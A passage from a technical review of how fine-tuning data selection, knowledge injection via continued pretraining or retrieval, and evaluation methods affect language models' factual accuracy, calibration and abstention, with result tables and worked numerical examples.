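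Pandia and colleagues did not test IFD itself. In *From Quantity to Quality*, IFD did better than both random selection and selection for variety. However, the judges in that paper compared open-ended responses, while Pandia and colleagues mainly measured accuracy. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that the benefit depends on the test. Selected subsets, including those chosen by IFD, improved knowledge and response quality but did not beat the full dataset on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

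### Selecting text that fits the model

Other methods favour text to which the model already assigns high probability. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that training data with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce better results on many tasks. *PPL-Factory* (2026) adjusts perplexity-based selection to the task and the amount of data, and reports that models reason better after training on the selected data than on the full dataset.

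Low-perplexity selection should remove some unknown facts, because an unfamiliar name or date raises the loss. In a long answer, however, one fact hardly affects the average loss. If an unknown birthplace raises the loss on one token from 0.1 to 5, the average over 200 tokens rises by only about 0.02. The answer's style and subject matter will usually have a larger effect.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, keep the instructions and choose among answers. Their method, GRAPE, collects several answers to each instruction and trains on the one to which the base model gives the highest probability. They compared it with other ways of choosing answers to the same 350,400 instructions. The table shows average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following:

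| Base model | Most probable answer (GRAPE) | Random answer | Least probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 28.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.6 | 46.1 | 42.6 |

The paper labels the last set of results "Highest", which presumably means highest perplexity. GRAPE's advantage over random answers was only 0.2 to 1.4 points on MMLU, so most of the gain was not in factual knowledge. On a separate dataset, GRAPE raised TruthfulQA scores by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

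GRAPE can't remove an unknown fact that appears in every candidate answer. If one answer leaves out Whitfield's birthplace, GRAPE may select it, which would help. But if the base model wrongly assigns a high probability to London as her birthplace and one candidate includes that error, GRAPE may select the false answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a confident language model can make wrong predictions with a log-perplexity close to zero. Builders should check the candidates before ranking them, as Zhang, Dai and Peng did in a smaller experiment on mathematics, logic and coding.

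They also found that a closer fit does not always help. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 on mathematics and coding after training on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of itself, compared with 36.8 after training on the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to the copy's less varied answers.

### NOVA combines familiarity with quality

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, argue that selecting for quality can increase hallucination. High-quality answers often contain expert knowledge and advanced detail, so a set chosen for quality may contain more facts that the base model doesn't know. Their method, NOVA, selects for both familiarity and quality:

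1. The base model writes ten responses to each instruction at a temperature of 0.7.
2. NOVA measures how much the model's internal activations differ at the end of these responses. A small spread suggests that the model is familiar with the subject.
3. A separate model groups responses that mean the same thing and finds the group that best matches the target. That group's share of the ten responses measures familiarity with the target.
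4. NOVA divides this share by the spread to get a familiarity score.
5. A quality model, trained on 3,751 examples that language experts had revised, scores the instruction and target.
6. NOVA ranks every example by familiarity and by quality, averages the two ranks, and keeps the best 5%, 10% or 15%.

If only one of the ten responses gives Leeds as Whitfield's birthplace, the target's share is 0.1. If none does, the share and the familiarity score are both meant to be zero, so NOVA, like SliCK, can't distinguish a confident false belief from ignorance. NOVA also compares whole answers, so two long biographies that differ on one fact may not count as a match.

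Si and colleagues tested NOVA with LLaMA-3-8B. The table shows results after training on Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's answers. LongFact prompts require long factual answers, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade how well the model follows instructions.

| Training examples | Biographies: correct claims | Claims per biography | LongFact: correct claims | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
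| All | 41.9% | 32.0 | 82.6% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by IFD | 46.7% | 39.2 | 82.0% | 65.0 |
| Top 5% by NOVA | 50.5% | 33.8 | 87.7% | 64.6 |
| Top 5% by quality alone | 43.7% | – | – | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6% | – | – | 48.6 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that familiarity matters, because the training sets are the same size. Selecting by familiarity gave a much higher share of correct claims than selecting by quality, but made the model far worse at following instructions. NOVA avoided that loss and kept much of the gain in accuracy.

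The results only partly support the argument against quality-based selection. Selecting by quality alone or by IFD produced a higher share of correct claims in biographies than training on the full dataset did. However, the IFD model also wrote more, so it made more wrong claims as well as more correct ones. Multiplying the averages gives about 18 correct and 21 wrong claims per biography for IFD, compared with 13 and 19 for the full dataset. NOVA had about 17 of each, so it added correct claims while reducing wrong ones.

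With the original Alpaca answers, NOVA raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 42.4% to 50.3%, and IFD raised it to 48.1%. IFD therefore achieved much of the improvement without testing knowledge. Both methods did worse when they kept 10% or 15% of the data than when they kept 5%, so training on fewer examples may itself help. The main comparisons don't include a random 5% sample, which would show how much.

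NOVA also raised the share of correct claims in biographies written by a larger model, LLaMA-3-70B, from 53.7% to 60.9%. When the 8B model answered from supplied documents, NOVA raised its average score from 38.1 to 45.3.

### What selection may do to calibration

No study appears to have measured ECE after selection by IFD, Superfiltering, GRAPE or NOVA. Evidence on abstention is also scarce. Si and colleagues report that every model they tested on biographies answered every question, so there is no sign that NOVA taught the model to abstain.

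They did check for overconfidence in each model's 15 lowest-scoring LongFact answers. The average perplexity was 1.22 for the full-data model, 1.32 for IFD and 1.42 for NOVA, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 82%, 76% and 70%. Lower confidence in bad answers is encouraging, but the test leaves out good answers, so a model that had become less confident in everything would show the same result.

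Selecting for difficulty probably has mixed effects. Targets the model doesn't already know can limit its confidence early in training, but learning them can make it forget other facts. Models trained on IFD-selected data also wrote longer biographies with more false statements, which would mislead readers unless the model expressed doubt about them.

Like Selective Token Masking, selecting for fit can raise token probabilities without improving accuracy. Suppose a model words a correct answer one way 60% of the time and another way 40%. If both wordings are among the candidates, GRAPE always keeps the more likely one, and training pushes its probability towards 100%. This doesn't change the agreement among samples if the researcher groups answers by meaning.

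Training on a small subset may help preserve calibration regardless of how the examples are chosen. Post-training tends to worsen calibration, as *BaseCal* also found, and a shorter run may move the model less from its starting point. To test this, researchers would need to compare a selected subset with a random one of the same size.

### Checking a selection rule

A practitioner can measure what a score does to unknown content before training:

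1. Apply the selection rule, then draw 200 examples at random from those it selects and 200 from those it rejects.
2. Probe the base model on each factual claim in the targets.
3. For each group, calculate the unknown share of these claims and the number of unknown claims per example.
4. Repeat the comparison within each type of task, such as explanations or short factual questions.

Suppose a score selects 200 examples and rejects another 200. The selected examples contain 900 factual claims, 270 of them unknown to the model, and the rejected ones contain 200, with 40 unknown. The unknown share is 30% in the selected group and 20% in the rejected group. The selected group has 1.35 unknown claims per example, compared with 0.2, partly because its answers contain more facts. If the two groups have similar unknown shares within each type of task, the score is selecting tasks that involve more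 facts rather than facts that are more obscure.

Claims in the same answer are often known or unknown together, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole examples, not single claims. At the price Becker and colleagues reported for their claim-by-claim probe, running a stronger model on 400 examples would cost about $5, plus the cost of generating the base model's answers.

The practitioner should also count the "I don't know" targets before and after selection, because a selection rule that discards most of them could undo earlier work to teach the model to abstain.

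## Where to put new knowledge the model must have

Removing unknown facts or training the model to abstain leaves a gap when it has to answer questions about those facts. It may need to know a new drug's interactions, a recent court ruling or a company's own records. A builder can supply such facts in three ways:

- SFT on question-and-answer pairs, with the new facts in the targets.
- Continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text of documents before SFT begins.
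- Retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages when a question arrives and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights don't change.

### Why question-and-answer pairs teach facts poorly

Gekhman and colleagues found that a short SFT run leaves most new facts unlearned, while a long one teaches them but makes the model forget some older ones. Kaplan and colleagues reduced this forgetting with self-distillation.

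A model can also memorise a pair without learning the fact in a usable form. Suppose the training data contains one question about where Clara Whitfield, the invented engineer, was born. Over several passes, the model can lower its loss by linking that exact question to "Leeds", without learning anything that would help it answer "Which engineer came from Leeds?" Models that learn "A is B" often fail on questions that run from B to A, which researchers call the reversal curse.

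If the data states the fact in twenty different ways, every statement still links Whitfield to Leeds, so learning that link lowers the loss on all twenty.

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues found that such variety helps. They continued pretraining three models of about 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages about recent US events, with up to ten paraphrases of each passage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 21.9% after training on the original passages alone, but reached 39.2% with the paraphrases.

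### Rewriting documents for continued pretraining

Paraphrasing eventually stops helping, because a passage has only so many rewordings. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, generate more varied text with a method called EntiGraph:

1. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document.
2. It takes them in pairs and threes and writes about how they are related, according to the document.
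3. The builder continues pretraining on this new text, mixed with some ordinary pretraining data.

A document may link A to B in one sentence and B to C in another without ever explaining how A relates to C. EntiGraph can produce a passage that explains this relation.

Yang, Band and colleagues used EntiGraph to turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. After training on the new text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the originals from memory, up from 39.5%. Training on the originals instead lowered its score. With retrieval and no training, the model scored 60.4%, so training on EntiGraph's text achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval. Combining the two raised the score to 62.6%.

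The new text also affected how many false statements the model made. When asked for longer summaries from memory, a model trained on the original books added mostly false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the important true claims and only a few more false ones.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the model propose its own ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or linking a new fact to something it already knows, and then write training text using each strategy. They compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words with each method. They tested the resulting models on questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia (SimpleWikiQA) and about company filings (FinanceBench).

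| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, adapted to the test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the right documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the SimpleWikiQA answers than the Active Reading text did, but the model learned less from them. The Active Reading text was less repetitive, which Lin, Berges and colleagues think is why the model learned more from it. However, Active Reading needs a lot of text. It used four billion words for 3,449 SimpleWikiQA questions, which is more than a million words per question.

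Teaching a model new facts can also make it lose older knowledge. As Lin, Berges and colleagues added more documents, the model recalled fewer of the SimpleWikiQA facts. They raised the learning rate thirtyfold to help it learn more, but this lowered its score on Natural Questions. Mixing in much more ordinary pretraining data restored that score and, unexpectedly, recall of the SimpleWikiQA facts. Natural Questions also draws on Wikipedia, which was part of the training material, so it is a weak test of whether the model kept unrelated knowledge.

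### Training compared with retrieval

Ovadia and colleagues tested continued pretraining and retrieval on events from 2023. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods and SFT on events from 2024, with questions that require combining several facts. All questions were multiple choice with four options.

| Events | Model | No new knowledge | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | SFT |
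|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 58.8% | 87.5% | – |
| 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 39.2% | 58.5% | – |
| 2024 | Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |

The continued-pretraining figures for 2023 include the ten paraphrases. Those for 2024 come from training on the articles alone.

SFT did best in the 2024 comparison, but this is poor evidence that it is the best way to add facts. Two language models wrote questions from the same passages, and Yang, Song and colleagues trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's. The tuned models had already practised on the events in the test. These models also answered through an added output layer that could only choose among the options, so the test doesn't show whether they could state the facts in text. SFT brought a similar gain on an older set of science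 questions, where new facts matter less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from practice with the question type.

The 2023 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues gives retrieval an advantage, because each question came from a single passage in the search collection. They found that no single number of retrieved passages was consistently best.

Newer models still have trouble learning recent facts. *RING* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B correctly answered 6.8% of English questions about 2025 news before tuning, 21.4% after tuning with LoRA and 26.9% after tuning all its weights.

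It is unclear whether training helps a model that also has retrieval. In the 2023 tests, Mistral scored 87.5% with retrieval alone and 83.0% when paraphrase training was added. EntiGraph training improved results with retrieval by about two points. EntiGraph used more varied text and mixed in ordinary data, which may have harmed the model's ability to use a prompt less than paraphrase training did, but neither study tested this.

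### Learning the facts before the skill

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, keep the facts and the skill of answering in separate modules. Each module is a set of LoRA weights that the builder can attach or remove:

1. Break the SFT targets into statements of fact, paraphrase each statement several times and train a knowledge module on the results.
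2. Freeze the knowledge module and train a skill module on the SFT examples with the knowledge module attached.
3. Remove the knowledge module, and use the base model with the skill module alone.

If θ is the base model's weights, K the knowledge module and S the skill module, the two training stages are

minimise over K: loss(θ + K) on the statements of fact

minimise over S: loss(θ + K + S) on the SFT examples, with K fixed

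and the finished model is θ + S. During the second stage, the facts in the targets are already available to the model, so the skill module has less reason to learn to guess.

Since the final model doesn't keep these facts, they don't have to be true. For biographies, Liu and colleagues invented people and made five versions of the knowledge about each one. One version might contain only a person's birth year and another only their birthplace. Each version had its own knowledge modules and a matching biography. The correct answer to the same request therefore differed by version, and the skill module could produce it only by using the attached knowledge. This wouldn't work with real people, because the base model may know a fact that the module lacks.

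The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues used only invented subjects for the biographies and medical summaries, and a mix of real and invented subjects for PopQA's short questions.

| Training | Biographies: correct claims | Claims per biography | Medical summaries: correct claims | PopQA: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on real examples | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
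| SFT on familiar real examples | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| SFT on the prerequisite-learning examples | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prerequisite learning | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The last two rows use the same SFT examples, so the large gap in biographies comes from learning the facts beforehand. Compared with SFT on real examples, prerequisite learning produced about as many correct claims per biography (roughly 7) but fewer wrong ones (9 instead of 14). It also raised the share of correct claims in Qwen2.5 14B's biographies from 25.9% to 39.2%. The gains on short questions were small.

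The skill module learned almost none of the invented facts. Without the knowledge module, the model correctly answered 4.0% of the short questions about them, compared with 58.0% after ordinary SFT on the same facts and 3.9% for a model that had never encountered them.

A builder who needs the model to have new facts would have to keep the knowledge module attached. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this by training two modules on conflicting facts about new invented people. For example, one person was an astrophysicist in the first module's training data and an architect in the second's. The model's answers matched the attached module's facts about 95% of the time. In principle, a company could replace such a module when its records change, but Liu and colleagues used only short questions about invented people and did not check whether the module disturbed the model's knowledge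 of real facts.

Liu and colleagues also used the number of paraphrases of each fact to teach the model how much certainty to express. Facts with 15 paraphrases got targets beginning "I'm sure", those with six got "I think it might be", and those with one got "I don't know, my guess is". The tuned model then tended to express more certainty about real subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. This suggests that it could detect how familiar a subject was, but Liu and colleagues did not report how often the answers with each phrase were right. In a separate test of plain abstention, the model still refused 33.6% of the questions it could answer, only slightly fewer than the 35.5% refused with a method like R-Tuning.

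### What happened to models built for science

Many specialised models combine continued pretraining with SFT. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scientific models with the general-purpose models they were built on. Each model wrote a paragraph about each of 2,500 concepts and then listed references.

The factuality score in the table is based on the share of claims that a survey article or encyclopedia entry supported. Token confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens, and a separate classifier rated how certain the wording sounded.

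| Scientific model | Training | Factuality, general model | Factuality, scientific model | Token confidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciLitLLM 7B | Continued pretraining, SFT | 0.652 | 0.598 | Lower | Less certain |
| SciLitLLM 14B | Continued pretraining, SFT | 0.667 | 0.604 | Higher | Less certain |
| S1-Base 8B | Continued pretraining, SFT | 0.671 | 0.605 | Lower | More certain |
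| S1-Base 32B | Continued pretraining, SFT | 0.660 | 0.608 | Higher | More certain |
| OpenScholar 8B | SFT, for use with retrieval | 0.650 | 0.628 | Lower | No clear change |
| SciTulu 7B | SFT | 0.627 | 0.632 | Lower | More certain |
| SciTulu 70B | SFT | 0.656 | 0.655 | Higher | More certain |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific models are less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. The group averages support this, but only two of the seven pairs, S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B, show both changes. Token confidence fell in all four smaller models and rose in all three larger ones. The average difference in wording was only 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

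Factuality fell most in the four models that had continued pretraining, so continued pretraining does not guarantee better factual accuracy. But the models also differed in their starting points and data, and the factuality score agreed with human judgments hardly better than chance. The evidence on references is stronger, because all seven scientific models were worse than their general counterparts at citing real publications, and the automatic check was right about 90% of the citations that a person reviewed. The study did not separate known from unknown facts, so it can't show that unknown facts caused the decline.

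### What each route does to confidence

These comparisons of the three routes measured accuracy, not calibration, so their effects on confidence are mostly a matter of inference.

SFT on new facts has the most direct evidence against it. When Prashant and colleagues taught a model about invented authors, its stated confidence became less accurate on other questions. Users also can't tell which new facts the model has learned securely, because the training targets state every fact flatly.

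Continued pretraining can leave facts half-learned. When asked who received a certain award in 2010, the model from one of Lin, Berges and colleagues' weaker runs named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. Such an error is hard for a user to spot. However, because SFT comes afterwards, the builder can probe the model again before writing the SFT targets to find out which facts it absorbed. The model may also become overconfident about subjects missing from the documents, as Zucchet and colleagues' small model did.

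Retrieval leaves the model's stored knowledge intact, but finding the right document does not guarantee a right answer. In the EntiGraph tests, the search system found the right article for 99.6% of questions, yet Llama 3 8B without extra training answered only 60.4% correctly. *FineTuneBench* (2024) cites evidence that models do not reliably follow supplied text, especially when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. A model given the correct passage may therefore still answer from memory.

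A wrong passage could also make a wrong answer look more certain, since token probability depends on the preceding text, but Kim and Kang did not test misleading search results. If the search returns nothing, the model has only its memory to use and will probably guess as it did before, unless it was trained on such cases. The multiple-choice tests can't show whether it would guess, because they forced it to pick an option.

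Some systems let the model decide when to search. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) warns that this often fails when the model knows just enough to give a confident but wrong answer, because it then never looks up the right one.

### A worked case with 5,000 product facts

Suppose a company wants a support assistant that can answer questions about 5,000 product facts. The company probes the base model and finds that it knows 1,000 of them but not the other 4,000. Of the 5,000 facts, 900 change monthly, such as prices and software versions, and the model currently knows 100 of those.

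| Facts | Number | Search collection | SFT targets without a passage | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, stable | 900 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known, changing | 100 | Yes | No | No |
| Unknown, stable | 3,200 | Yes | No | Only if the assistant must work without search |
| Unknown, changing | 800 | Yes | No | No |

All 5,000 facts go into the search collection, where the company can correct a price by editing one record. The company can also use the 900 known, stable facts as ordinary SFT targets. These should include facts the model recalls only some of the time, since training only on the facts it recalls most reliably can make it overconfident.

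The 100 known facts that change are easy to overlook. Next month the model's stored values for them will be outdated, and it may give them without searching. The assistant should therefore always search when a question concerns a price or version, even if the model's confidence appears high.

The unknown facts can still appear in SFT if the prompt includes the relevant record. The model then has to read the answer instead of recalling it, which should remove most of the incentive to guess. The builder can check this by measuring how much the record raises the target's probability. The training set should also cover cases where search goes wrong:

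- The record is about a different product, and the target says that the information is missing.
- The search returns nothing, and the target says the same.
- The record contradicts what the model remembers, and the target follows the record.

For the last case, the builder can adapt Liu and colleagues' design by writing two records that give an invented product different battery lives, and a separate target for each record. If search fails on about 5% of real questions, roughly 5% of these examples should train the model to say that the information is missing.

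Continued pretraining on the 3,200 unknown, stable facts is worthwhile mainly if the assistant has to work offline. At 50 tokens each, the facts total 160,000 tokens. EntiGraph produced about 350 tokens for every original one, and the same ratio here would give about 56 million tokens of training text. The builder would mix in ordinary pretraining data and then probe the model again. If the model now knew 2,200 of the facts, the builder could use those as SFT targets and would train it to answer "I don't know" to questions about the other 1,000. For the 900 changing facts, the offline assistant should refer users to the current price list or release notes, because any value it learned could be wrong within a month.

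## Checking calibration and coverage after training

A data builder has to test the tuned model on new questions to find out whether her selection method preserved calibration, because she can't tell from the training loss. She also has to test models trained without the selection and compare how often each model declines to answer.

### A test plan

1. Before training, probe the base model and set aside questions from each knowledge category, such as 500 from each of SliCK's four. Choose questions about people and things that don't appear in the training data.
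2. Add 200 questions that have no answer, because they contain a false premise or an invented name, and 200 answerable questions with similar wording.
3. Add questions from a subject that the training data doesn't cover.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original data (plain SFT) and another on the selected data. If the selection removes examples, fine-tune a further copy on a random subset of the same size.
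5. Train every copy for the same number of steps with the same settings, and save each at the same points.
6. Put the same questions to the base model and all the saved copies, and grade every answer in the same way.

Equal training length matters because confidence can keep rising throughout training. Suppose a filter removes 36% of 10,000 examples and each model makes three passes through its data. The plain SFT model trains on 30,000 examples, counting repeats, and the filtered model on 19,200. The filtered model might then look better calibrated only because it trained for less time. Training it on 30,000 examples as well would take about 4.7 passes through its 6,400 examples, and it may memorise more of them. The fairest comparison is with the model trained on a random subset, which has the same number of repeats.

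The base model should answer the held-out questions again, because its earlier answers determined their categories. The categories sort questions by whether the model gets them right, so even a perfectly calibrated model will look miscalibrated within a category. Comparing models within each category still helps to show where a change occurred. For an overall ECE, the builder should weight each category by its share of the questions users will ask.

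Results also need separate figures for each subject. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on nine data mixtures and compared their average confidence before and after SFT. Among models with 240 million parameters, those that were more confident on science questions before SFT usually remained so afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.82. On tests of whether one sentence implies another, the correlation was only 0.21. In models with 1 billion parameters, the science correlation fell to 0.49. A high correlation means that the models kept their ranking by confidence, but all of them could still have become overconfident. The differences nonetheless suggest that SFT reshapes confidence more in some subjects than in others, and that a small trial model may be a poor guide to a larger one.

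### Matching the measure to the kind of confidence

| What the builder reads | Score | Suitable measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, multiple choice | Probability of the chosen option | ECE, AUROC | May not match confidence in free text |
| Token probability, free text | Average over the answer's tokens | AUROC, and ECE with caution | Depends on wording and on the prompt |
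| Agreement among samples | Share of the largest group of matching answers | ECE, AUROC | Consistent mistakes look certain |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase | ECE for each stated value, Brier score, AUROC | Many models state only a few high values |
| Hedging | A judge's rating of how decisive the answer sounds | Gap between decisiveness and agreement | Depends on the judge |
| Abstention | Counts of answers and refusals | Coverage, over-refusal, penalised score | The preferred model depends on the penalty |

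The average token probability of a free-text answer does not estimate whether the answer is right, and its value depends on the type of average. For example, token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 and a geometric mean of 0.43. A builder should therefore compare ECEs for free text only when they were calculated with the same formula.

### How ECE can mislead

Wide groups can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 82% confidence and gets 77 right, then gives 100 at 88% and gets 93 right. With ten groups, all 200 answers fall between 80% and 90%. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty groups, the two sets separate and the ECE is 5 percentage points. Splitting groups can never lower the ECE, so comparing models requires using the same groups for each. The Brier score avoids the problem because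 it needs no groups, but it also changes with accuracy.

Small samples push the ECE up, because chance alone creates a gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its confidence evenly over ten groups, its expected ECE would be about 7 points on 200 questions and 2 points on 2,000. A model that often abstains has fewer answers to measure, so chance inflates its ECE more. It usually also skips the harder questions, so the builder should compare two models on the questions that both answered.

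To estimate how much chance affects the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator can keep the model's confidences and randomly mark each answer right or wrong, using its confidence as the probability of being right. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test. If the measured ECE is within that range, the test has not detected miscalibration.

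Grading errors can also look like miscalibration, or hide it. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and 80% are right. If the grader rejects one in ten of the right answers, the measured accuracy is 72% and the ECE appears to be 8 points. With the same grader, an underconfident model that gave every answer 72% would look perfectly calibrated. Exact match is especially risky because SFT teaches a model the format of the reference answers, so the grader may reject more of the base model's right answers than the tuned model's. A model judge reduces this problem, but the builder should check a sample of its grades for each model by hand.

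The grader and the answer key should stay fixed during a comparison. When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, corrected two answers in one of its accuracy tests and updated the grading model, it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, 2026). The company also began asking each question 25 times instead of 10, which narrowed the average 95% confidence interval from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. Repeats reduce the noise from sampling answers, but they can't make up for having too few questions.

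### Tuned models compared with their base models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE (in percentage points) on MMLU for six open models in three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its usual chat format.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
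| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The models' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On average, tuning added 3.7 points to accuracy and 13.1 points to the ECE, and the chat format added another 1.1 points to accuracy and 2.7 to the ECE.

These ECEs cover the probabilities of all four options, which makes them smaller than the more common version that uses only the chosen option. For example, a model that gives 97% to its choice and 1% to each other option, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of 27 points by the common version and 13.5 by this one.

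Base models' stated confidence is much less well calibrated than their token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option, the average ECE was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned ones in the chat format. A base model is therefore a poor standard for stated confidence, even if its token probabilities are well calibrated.

They also found that tuned models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The average difference was 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

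Moving the answer into the user's message before asking about it usually improved calibration. In the MMLU test, however, three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The effect also appeared on free-text questions, though it was mostly smaller. A test should present answers the same way for every model.

Instruction-tuned models have usually been through preference training or reinforcement learning as well as SFT. The makers of Olmo 2 released a version of the model from each stage. For the 7-billion-parameter model's token probabilities on TriviaQA, *BaseCal* reports an ECE of 16.3 points after SFT, 19.6 after preference training and 21.2 after reinforcement learning. Most of the final error was already present after SFT.

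### Using the base model to correct the tuned one

BaseCal takes the tuned model's answer but gets the confidence from the base model. In the simpler version, ReEval, the base model reads the question and the tuned model's answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens:

confidence = (1 / T) Σ_t P_base(token t | question, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the answer. This requires running a second model for every answer. The other version, Proj, avoids most of that cost by learning to estimate the base model's internal activations:

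1. Run both models on the same questions and the tuned model's answers, and record their final-layer activations.
2. Train a linear function, Wh + b, to turn the tuned model's activations, h, into the base model's.
3. For a new answer, apply this function and pass the result through the base model's output layer to get the token probabilities.

Neither version needs reference answers or changes what the tuned model writes. The table compares them with the tuned model's own token probabilities and with temperature scaling, which does need reference answers. ECE is in percentage points.

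| Tuned model | Test | Own probabilities | ReEval | Proj | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 34.1 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 21.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 45.3 | 24.6 | 24.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 55.6 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 13.0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Natural Questions | 44.0 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 7.4 |

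BaseCal removed most of the calibration error on TriviaQA, but the models remained badly calibrated on Natural Questions. Temperature scaling did better than BaseCal on Natural Questions when the builder had reference answers from that dataset. On other datasets, its ECE was 8.9 points higher on average, while Proj's hardly changed.

The method corrects a score that an application can use, but does not change the wording of the answer. It may fail on facts that the model learned during fine-tuning, because the base model would give correct answers about them a low probability. It therefore suits models whose builders kept new facts out of the SFT targets. The experiments covered short factual answers and multiple-choice questions, not long answers or complex reasoning.

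ReEval also helps diagnose miscalibration. The base model's scores and the tuned model's own scores refer to the same answers, so any difference in ECE comes from confidence alone. If the base model's scores are much better calibrated, training has distorted the tuned model's confidence.

### Counting what the model no longer answers

Calibration measured only on the questions a model answers leaves out the ones it refuses. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 answerable questions. Model A answers all of them, and model B refuses 400. When the builder makes B answer those 400, it gets 120 right.

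| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 620 | 450 |
| Wrong answers | 380 | 150 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 400 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 62% | 75% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 21% |
| Score with a penalty of 0.5 | 430 | 375 |
| Score with a penalty of 2 | −140 | 150 |

The over-refusal rate here is the number of questions B refused but could have answered (120) divided by the number it could answer (570). Some of the 120 may have been counted as answerable only because of lucky guesses, which repeated sampling would help to identify.

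The score is

score = right − k × wrong

where k is the penalty for a wrong answer and an abstention counts as zero. Model A is better when k is 0.5, and model B is better when k is 2. The scores are equal at about 0.74, because A gives 170 more right answers than B and 230 more wrong ones.

The builder can choose k by deciding how likely an answer must be to be correct before it is worth giving. Answering has a positive expected score only when that probability is above k / (1 + k), which is one third for a penalty of 0.5 and two thirds for a penalty of 2. A brainstorming tool might use the lower figure and a medical reference tool a much higher one. With no penalty, any guess that has a chance of being correct raises the expected score. Artificial Analysis (2025) criticises this as an incentive for models to attempt every question.

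A simple confidence threshold on A might do better still. If 470 of A's 600 most confident answers are right, withholding the other 400 gives 470 right and 130 wrong, which is better than B at any penalty.

Accuracy comparisons between confidence scores need equal coverage. *BaseCal* reports that Proj gives higher accuracy than the model's own probabilities at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. But Proj's scores tend to be lower, so the same threshold probably rejects more answers.

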